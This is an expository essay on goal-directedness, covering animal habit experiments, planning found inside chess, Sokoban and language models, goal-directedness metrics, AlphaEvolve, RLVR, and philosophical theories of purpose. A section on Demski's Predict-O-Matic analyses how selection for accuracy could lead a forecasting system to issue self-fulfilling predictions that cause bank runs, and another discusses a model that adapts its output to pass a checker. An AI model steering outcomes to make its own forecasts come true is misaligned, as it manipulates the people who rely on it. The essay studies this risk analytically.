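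The rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free pellets. Both groups had been ill, and both had eaten both foods in the same box, so neither general sickness nor a dislike of the box explains the difference. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to a food they now disliked. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this pellet and that the pellet was now bad.

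The sight of the lever might simply have become associated with the pellet, and so become unpleasant along with it. Dickinson and three colleagues tested this possibility in 1996 with a single pole that rats could push left for one food and right for another. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The rats saw the same pole either way, so the difference had to come from what they had learned about the two actions.

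In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training rats received, letting some earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others 500. He then gave all the rats injections that made them ill. Half of each group received them after eating the pellets, and the other half, the controls, received them at a separate time. Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the controls. Among the rats that had earned 500, the aversion made no clear difference to pressing, even though these rats also rejected the pellets.

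The usual interpretation is that long training had turned lever-pressing into a habit, so the lever triggered it directly, without the rat representing the pellet and its value. This fits the 500-pellet rats well, because they clearly had the new information about the food but didn't use it. Before the illness, an observer would probably have judged them the more determined food-seekers.

However, longer training doesn't reliably produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats trained extensively on more than one action stayed sensitive to devaluation, perhaps because a choice between actions keeps their different outcomes relevant. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training. The devaluation test shows how an animal is controlling an action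 at the time of the test, which we can't infer from the number of pellets it has earned.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can intervene directly on an artificial network's activations, the lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results. They can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact. To test whether the network uses particular activations, researchers can replace them with activations from another run, a method called activation patching. If the output changes, the network uses what was replaced.

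In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but they studied the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. A pawn has to take the knight, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should help it choose the knight move.

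To test this, they made small changes to the board that altered the best move, then patched in the activations from the changed board one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the later move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the largest effect from any of the 61 other squares averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted the later move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

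This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show that the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considered several lines, although this varied greatly with the position.

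A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of Leela would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. When they repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, they found look-ahead that still affected the probability of the right move. However, the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87 per cent of the puzzles required a sacrifice.

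Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before, so the caution is sometimes useful. A planning mechanism found in a network may therefore contribute to the choice without deciding it, as when a driver works out a quick route through an alley and then takes the main road anyway.

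### A planner that nobody built

Leela learned from the results of an explicit search, so it might have picked up some look-ahead from that search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned from rewards alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no explicit model of what its actions would do and no planning program.

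Bush and colleagues could use their probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The combined predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent used this information, they built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the numbers for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level the long way.

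| Route altered | Numbers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | From random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path | From random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random probes also often sent the agent the long way, and for the agent's own path their success rates varied by more than 30 percentage points between probes. Some of them probably just made the agent avoid the short route. But the trained probes did much better, especially in the third layer, and altering the activations changed both the agent's route and the plan that could be read from the network.

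The agent also benefits from more computation. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps before starting, its internal plans became more accurate predictions of what it would do. During training, such a pause began to help it solve extra levels at about the time its plans became readable. Unlike in the square-root program, the extra computation improves a route the agent hasn't yet taken.

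In Bush and colleagues' study, the evidence that the agent rejects bad plans is mainly examples in which it seems to abandon an impossible route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in their own Sokoban network that could reject such plans. Activations extend possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goal. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over. They reverse-engineered only part of the network, but the mechanism recognisably generates and tests plans.

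I think the Sokoban agents are the best evidence so far that training can produce explicit search. But Bush and colleagues changed the agent's routes, not its goal, so their interventions don't show that it could plan for a different goal, such as pushing boxes away from targets. Unlike the delivery robot's destination, the Sokoban agent's goal may be built into the way it plans.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

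A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and nothing in this procedure requires it to plan how a line will end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans line endings anyway. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have picked "rabbit" beforehand and written toward it.

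They found activations for "rabbit" at the line break before the second line. When they suppressed these, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted activations for "green", the model ended the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. The same interventions at other positions had no effect. This is persuasive, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that the evidence rests on a small number of examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't examine in the same way.

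In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a plan to cause a later word and also to shape the words that lead up to it. The second requirement excludes cases such as "The capital of Texas is Austin", where a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas" but would write "is" in any case. Their simplest test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to say "accountant".

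The experiments used Qwen-3 models of several sizes. The largest of the five models examined internally, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), usually chose "an" correctly, and suppressing its activations for the coming noun made it do so less often. Boosting those activations fivefold in smaller models greatly improved their choices in cases where they had failed. Neither change had much effect where the right word was "a", presumably because the models would have written the more common word anyway.

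Couplets gave a weaker result. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen steered it toward a different sound, it produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The model seemed to keep track of the sound it needed without preparing the line for a particular ending.

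Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Steering changed the rhyme in most of them and also affected the words before it. They also took the second lines of finished couplets, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to complete what was left. It picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words must already have favored that rhyme. They drew the stronger conclusion that this kind of planning is universal.

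In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched activations in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In several models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B clearly used this information there. Patching the line break at the most effective layer made it produce the new rhyme in 63 per cent of its lines. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because there were only five pairs of prompts. In the other models, the effect was close to zero.

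The disagreement is partly about where to intervene. In nearly all the models, changing the activations on the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. But the second line has to rhyme with this word, so a model that improvised would also produce the new rhyme, by attending to the altered word when it reached the end of the line. Steering at this position is therefore evidence of planning only if the middle of the second line also changes to prepare for the new rhyme. Equally, a model with no plan at the line break might still plan from information stored on the earlier word. The open models clearly carry information about the rhyme forward, but how much they prepare for it is still in dispute.

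### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is, which would be especially useful when nobody can see inside the system. The measure is based on how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

They compare the system with an imaginary goal-seeker that prefers better options but makes mistakes. It chooses an option with a probability proportional to e^(b × value), where the value is how well the option serves the goal on average, and b is how consistently the goal-seeker follows its preference. If b is zero, it chooses at random. For a single choice among k options, the score is:

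goal-directedness = average of log2(k × p)

Here p is the probability that the goal-seeker would choose the option the system took, using the value of b that best predicts the choices. The score for a series of choices is the sum of the scores for each choice.

A mouse at a fork in a maze can smell which branch has the cheese. The branch with the cheese is worth 1 and the empty branch is worth 0. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting goal-seeker does the same, and the score is 0.8 × log2(1.6) + 0.2 × log2(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. The table gives the scores of four mice under two arrangements.

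| Mouse | Cheese always on the left | Cheese on a random side |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Always turns left | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Turns at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A mouse that always turns left gets a perfect score for seeking the cheese if the cheese is always on the left. Moving the cheese would distinguish this mouse from one that seeks the cheese, so the formula's result depends on which situations are tested. The score also doesn't show how a mouse finds the cheese. A mouse that follows a smell by reflex scores the same as one that imagines eating the cheese.

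A low score might also mean that the mouse has a poor nose. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate ability from effort. They first measured what a model could do on parts of a task, then calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. A model falls short of its own ability if, for example, it measures blocks accurately when that is its only job but carelessly when building a tall tower.

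One study tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they did not fully use their abilities to pursue the goal they were given. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are no guide to current ones. The scores also don't separate implicit from explicit goals, because a model could use its abilities fully while carrying out a well-learned routine without any plan.

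### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections to the formula is that in a maze without cheese, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders can't be told apart from one that is pursuing cheese. But the formula gives a score of zero in that case, because both branches are worth the same and the imaginary goal-seeker can only guess. A zero means that the goal doesn't help to predict the mouse's behavior, which seems right.

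Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want cheese now, or only to claim it for later. Watching the mouse run toward cheese, however often, can't settle all of these questions, and a researcher has to choose the candidate goals before calculating anything. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the method becomes impractical when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, either may be bluffing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

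They think that inspecting a system's internals doesn't remove the difficulty. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. They add that a goal may also lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow.

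That experiment counts against reading goals straight from raw weights, but not against the methods used on the Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues read the activations of one running network, changed them and predicted what it would do, without needing to assume that other planners store their plans in the same way.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system, though they may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Most of this is compatible with there being something objective to measure. The score depends on which goal we ask about and what we compare it with, but once we have chosen, anyone who watches the 80 per cent mouse for long enough will get 0.28 bits. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, another forum essay, treats goal-directedness as a matter of what a system would do across a range of situations. Since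 nobody can test every situation, it sensibly uses knowledge of the system's internals to work out what the system would do.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather simulate agents in realistic surroundings and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises. That would produce richer records, but someone would still have to decide what to vary. With their yellow-seeking mouse, for example, an experimenter can put a yellow sponge in one branch and white cheese in the other, seal off the smell, and see where the mouse goes. If it runs to the sponge, "seeks cheese" was the wrong description of what guides it, whatever we call its goal. There will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and until someone tests them, the choice between those descriptions is partly up to us.

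## Does a language model become goal-seeking when its outputs are selected?

The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, so selection can evidently produce a planner. But selection doesn't always change what produces the candidates. With a language model, where the goal is depends on whether a developer only selects among finished answers, feeds the selected answers back as new input, or uses them to change the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds).

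### Keeping the best of N answers

Suppose a teacher asks a model for 64 proofs of a theorem, and a program scores them and keeps the best. This is best-of-N sampling, with N = 64. The program filters the proofs once and does not change the model, so the model would produce a 65th proof the same way it produced the first.

Unlike the fair coin, the model has some information about what the teacher wants, because her request is part of its input. This is why the candidates are proofs and not recipes. But the model has no information about the scorer, so a different standard would change the verdicts and leave the candidates the same, as with the delivery robot's blind list of plans. Any direction the model has toward proving theorems was there before the scorer was attached.

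The filter can still be very effective. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries, called pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds only 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 tries. Best-of-N returns that success only if the scorer gives it the highest score.

### Feeding the winners back

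Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that turns this filter into cumulative selection. A user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores programs. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It takes a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores and a description of the task.
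3. A language model proposes a change to the parent.
4. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new program and its score go into the database.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike Strassen's, they couldn't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

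In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Davis (2025) doubted that AlphaEvolve's new procedure for multiplying matrices mattered much. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he estimated that the procedure needs between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications when the matrices contain only real numbers. The general method has held up well, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, although the two systems' computing budgets were not matched.

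*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports later work with AlphaEvolve, says that AlphaEvolve's loop "mimics natural selection". That describes the database fairly but not the generator. A mutation in a bacterium doesn't depend on what would help it, whereas the language model's proposals depend on the task and on earlier scores. In the matrix run, one change to the program included a comment that it would encourage "low-rank solutions". A solution's rank is the number of multiplications it uses, which the evaluation function was scoring. The comment alone doesn't show why the model made the change. But the results got worse when Novikov and colleagues removed the explicit context from the prompts, and also when they gave the model the original program every time instead of the recent winners.

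If the user changed the evaluation function halfway through, the prompts would soon contain different winners and scores, and the model's proposals would change with them. So the goal affects the generator here, unlike in best-of-N, but only through the prompt. The weights stay the same, so the run would not affect how the model responds to its next user. The loop as a whole is persistent, like the full cycle in Dawkins's program.

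Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve, suggests that this division is less clear. Experts spent months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The evaluation function at first captured the expert's goal only roughly, and the expert improved the function by seeing what the system did with it.

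### Changing the weights

The simplest way to make selection change the model itself is to train it on the selected outputs. A developer samples many answers to each problem, discards the wrong ones, and adjusts the model's weights to make the remaining answers more probable. The updated model then generates the next batch of answers.

If training copied the selected answers perfectly, the altered model, like the guided coin, would match the filter's output without discarding anything. Real training approximates this and changes how the model answers other problems.

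Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The method then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if negative. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can verify the answers.

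This kind of selection can't reward an answer the model never generated. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that when all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

If a developer removes the checker after training, the model will still give correct answers more often than it did before training, because the checker's standard is now built into the model. If the developer then attaches a different checker without retraining, the model's answers will still suit the first checker's standard.

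### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues questioned whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. They compared each trained model with its base model, which had learned from text but had not yet had RLVR training. The tests included school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME24), programming and questions about images.

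The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries at each problem. In another experiment, average first-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries fell.

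An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one try | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, one try | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one try | 11% | 45% |
| Average, 256 tries | 99.7% | 50% |

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. They also found that the base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR mostly concentrates a model's output on solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve more problems.

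*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to what happens during training on problems like B. If the model solves such a problem 2 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Training can then settle on a wrong approach before the right one appears.

The main objection is that the totals hide some gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more became unsolvable. They then tried a method that concentrates training on problems the model hasn't yet solved. A wrong answer scores −1, so the model can learn from a group of failures by making those answers less likely. The table gives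 the percentage of problems solved within 256 tries.

| Benchmark | Base model | Standard training (REINFORCE) | Concentrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The concentrated method also raised first-try scores on all four benchmarks, for example from 24.4 to 37.1 per cent on MinervaMath. This is good evidence that training can avoid the losses. The evidence that it goes beyond the base model is weaker, because the only large gain is on AIME 2025, where ten percentage points is three of the 30 problems. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each try will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

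Longer training has given mixed results. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve. But when Chen and colleagues increased training from 5 passes through the problems to 20, first-try success on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Cai and colleagues got an average gain of 9.8 points over the base models at 256 tries, compared with a loss of 0.5 points for standard training. However, their method also shows the model a small number of worked solutions from a teacher, so the gain can't be attributed to selection alone.

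The latest study mostly supports the view that training concentrates a model's existing solutions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a billion-parameter model on GSM8K during training. First-try success rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and success within 256 tries rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take the initial 94.5 per cent as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But if training only concentrated existing solutions, success within 256 tries should not have risen, unless the rise was noise. More persuasively, the classifiers they trained to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training.

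On balance, standard RLVR seems mainly to concentrate probability on solutions a model can already produce, and the model often loses rare solutions. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for the largest training runs.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that training didn't enable the model to solve anything new, it could still have made the model more goal-directed. The guided coin never produced a walk that the fair coin couldn't produce, yet it steered toward +2 at every step.

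### A goal or a set of habits?

A trained model that tends to give correct answers may represent correctness as a goal, or it may only have acquired habits that usually produce them. The checker can't distinguish the two because it evaluates only the answers. During this training, the reward determines how the weights change but isn't part of the model's input, and the model can improve without representing the reward.

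Evolution is the usual comparison. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". People like sugar because eating it helped their ancestors, and they still like it when it damages their teeth. But the essay also stresses that evolution produced brains that plan decades ahead, often for goals only loosely connected with reproduction. So selection for a result can produce creatures with explicit goals, but those goals may differ from that result.

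One reason to expect habits is that the reward is coarse. The essay describes a hypothetical business whose only feedback, after millions of decisions, is whether it goes bankrupt. A model that writes a thousand words and receives a single mark gets similarly little feedback. If a correct answer includes a pointless remark, training makes the remark more probable along with everything else. Over many answers the effect should cancel out, but only if the remark is equally common in wrong answers.

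Chen and colleagues describe a habit of roughly this kind. Their checker looks for the final answer in a box. When they relaxed the rule about where the box had to be, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, because some of its apparent mistakes had been formatting errors. The checker had been selecting for formatting as well as mathematics. Chen and colleagues suspect that part of the early gain from RLVR comes from learning to present answers properly.

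Varied training problems favour goal-seeking, because search is more useful when there are many different cases, as in the toy model from Hubinger and colleagues. But the reward alone doesn't determine whether a language model becomes goal-seeking, so we have to test the particular model.

For example, we could tell the model that today's checker reads only the first line, without asking it to change anything. If it still puts the answer in a box at the end, it is probably following a habit. If it moves the answer to the first line, it is using information about the checker to choose what to write, though it might be doing so to pass the check or just to help the person who mentioned the first line.

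### A predictor that makes itself right

In the story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (LessWrong, October 2019), Demski imagines how selection for accurate prediction could create a goal of changing the world, though this seems unlikely. A company builds a machine that predicts everything, from politics to the weather. An intern points out that people will act on its predictions, so several predictions could each come true if the machine announced them. The inventor proposes choosing among them at random, which horrifies the intern because whole nations might depend on the choice.

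Suppose the machine predicts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 10 per cent chance, most customers stay calm and the chance is 10 per cent. If it announces 98 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 98 per cent. If we score forecasts by squared error, a forecast q that matches the true chance has an average error of q × (1 − q). That is 0.09 for the 10 per cent forecast and about 0.02 for the 98 per cent forecast. Selection for accuracy therefore favours the forecast that causes the bank run, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

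A more extreme forecast could lower the average error further. If announcing 100 per cent made the real chance 99 per cent, the average error would be 0.01, although the forecast would no longer be quite honest.

Selection can have this effect only if people hear the forecast and respond to it, and the score depends on what happens after they respond. The training procedure must also compare the eventual scores of different forecasts, so that it can reinforce the one with the better score.

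Ordinary language-model training on existing text meets none of these conditions. The model predicts the next word of a document, and its prediction cannot change that word, so it can improve its score only by matching the text more closely. Reinforcement learning on mathematics does compare different answers, but the model's output cannot change the correct answer to a problem such as 17 × 24, which is 408.

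A company might also retrain its machine on the outcomes of its own forecasts, treating them as ordinary data. If the machine has been announcing a 10 per cent chance of failure, about one bank in ten fails, so retraining leaves the forecast about the same. If it starts at 60 per cent and the alarm causes 75 per cent of banks to fail, retraining pushes the forecast upward, perhaps all the way to 98. The machine ends up with a self-fulfilling forecast in both cases, but which one it reaches depends on where it started, not on which is easier to get right.

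*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how a model could make self-fulfilling predictions without being rewarded for influence. Suppose the model has learned that certain predictors are always right, and it revises its forecast repeatedly until the whole story seems plausible. It may settle on a disaster partly because one of those predictors would announce it, without identifying that predictor as itself. This requires the model to forecast by repeated revision, and a model can be accurate on ordinary text without forecasting that way.

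Selection can also happen outside training. Suppose many companies sell forecasts, each to its own town, and customers drop the services with the worst records. Some services happen to be pessimistic, and their warnings cause bank runs that make their predictions come true. After a few years, mostly pessimistic services remain, although none of them had to intend a bank run or even represent its own influence. To test whether a surviving service was using that influence, we could tell it that the government now guarantees all deposits, so customers will ignore its warnings. A service that was only pessimistic by habit would keep predicting failures and start to be wrong.

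## What follows for naturalistic accounts of purpose?

The pessimistic forecasting services stayed in business because their warnings caused bank runs. Whether the services ever had the purpose of causing bank runs depends on what counts as a purpose.

A naturalistic theory explains purpose with the kinds of causes that science already recognises. It has to use something in the past or present to explain what a future goal seems to explain. It also has to establish whether the purpose is in the thing itself or only in our description of it. The hardest part is often explaining what sets the standard by which a purposive thing can fail.

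Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, treat this standard as part of what goal-directedness is. One of their examples is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't detect an injury as such. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein they reliably meet when a vessel is torn. Clots sometimes form when they shouldn't and block an artery. Every molecule in such a clot obeys the laws of chemistry, so chemistry alone doesn't make the clot a mistake. Hill and colleagues say an action is correct if it is effective in the organism's environment, but a theory of purpose should also explain why that is the standard.

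### The duplicate with no history

Historical theories take the standard from past selection, which is an ordinary earlier cause and still leaves room for a particular heart to malfunction.

The accidental duplicate of the walker is the usual test for historical theories of purpose. Philosophers call such a creature a swampman because, in the standard story, it forms by chance in a swamp. On a strict historical theory, pumping isn't the purpose of its heart, even if the heart pumps well.

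Ramana, Steve and John discuss whether to accept this in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a conversation on an online forum. Ramana thinks that evolution explains how something as improbable as a working heart came to exist, but he wants to know what about the heart now gives it a function. Steve replies that many philosophers do accept the odd result. They even accept that when the duplicate says the swamp smells terrible, it isn't thinking about the swamp. He admits that this position is uncomfortable.

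The duplicate might soon acquire functions. On Garson's version of the theory, its synapses would have them once competition had eliminated some synapses and kept others. But suppose the accident also gave the duplicate a leaking heart valve. A doctor would immediately call the valve defective, although it has no history to set a standard. A historical theorist can say that the doctor is comparing it with ordinary people's valves, which do have such a history. That may explain why the doctor uses the word "defective", but the leak would harm the duplicate even if there were no ordinary people.

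*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) raises a different objection. Some philosophers of biology think that natural selection is only a statistical summary of many births and deaths and not a cause, just as a class's average height summarises the pupils' heights without making any of them tall. If they are right, selection can't be the earlier cause that historical theories need. However, a historical theorist could probably appeal to the individual events instead. Pumping caused particular animals to live long enough to breed, even if "selection" is only a name for the total of such events.

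### Direction from outside

Present-dynamics theories attribute goals to a system based on what it does now, regardless of its history. The duplicate corrects its course as well as the original did, so on these theories it has goals from the start.

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) try to explain in naturalistic terms how goal-directed things correct their course. They argue that the guidance always comes from a larger structure, which they call a field, that encloses the thing it guides. A homing torpedo moves within the sound that spreads from a ship, and a bacterium moves within a chemical gradient around its food. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, it can return as long as it can still detect the ship's sound.

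Babcock and McShea's best argument is that guidance can't be internal, even when the mechanism is, because the mechanism lacks the necessary information. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west, but they stop this daily movement in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. Their genes and growth mechanisms bend the stem but don't contain the sun's position. Similarly, the torpedo needs its electronics to steer, but they have no information about where the ship is until sound arrives.

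Babcock and McShea argue that an embryo only seems to be a counterexample. Its genes are deep inside it, but no gene contains a map of the backbone. Chemical gradients that span many cells guide each cell to its place. Without them, every cell would need complete instructions for where to go and when, and a single error could ruin the embryo. They compare this to a self-driving car with no map, in which someone has programmed every turn for every possible trip.

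They also extend the theory to evolution. A species lives within its ecological surroundings, which direct it over many generations as the gradient directs the cell. On this view, selection does direct a lineage, but the direction comes from the surroundings and can change when they change.

Babcock and McShea's theory is least convincing about people. A shopper's wish for bread seems to be inside her, but they propose that it surrounds her conscious thoughts, as an electric field surrounds a charged particle, and nudges them back toward bread when they wander. They admit that neuroscientists know little about how wishes lead to thought and action. So in the clearest cases of purpose, the theory depends on a guess about how the brain is organized.

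It also has trouble explaining simple differences in direction. One plant may grow toward a lamp and another away from it. The lamp's position can guide both, so the difference must come from something inside the plants. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that switches from one response to the other, and suggest that a larger field inside the organism controls the switch. But if the response never switches, such a field may have nothing to control.

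All present-dynamics theories have trouble explaining how a system can fail to reach its goal. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if a goal is simply the state a system settles into, then every system reaches its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing is to die. Naming the goal in advance avoids this problem, as it did for the programs, but then the standard comes from whoever named it. Babcock and McShea offer the enclosing field as a regularity among systems that we already regard as goal-directed, not as a definition of purpose.

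### Keeping oneself going

In organisational theories, the standard comes from what a system must do to continue existing. Unlike a rock, an organism has to keep rebuilding itself to last. A heart is for pumping because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need blood to keep working, and the heart needs them in return. On this account, the duplicate's heart has a function from its first beat, and the leaking valve counts as defective without any reference to ancestors.

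Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea to behaviour. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed, since each performance makes the next more likely. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. A person has a web of habits that support one another, and an action can help or harm that web.

Goals are nested within this web. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a particular tall glass. He finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop, and finally gets some from a café. Then he has to find the glass. Each failure matters because something further depended on success, so he tries the next option. If a robot merely stops and records "failed", nothing further depends on its success, so they deny that it has a goal of its own.

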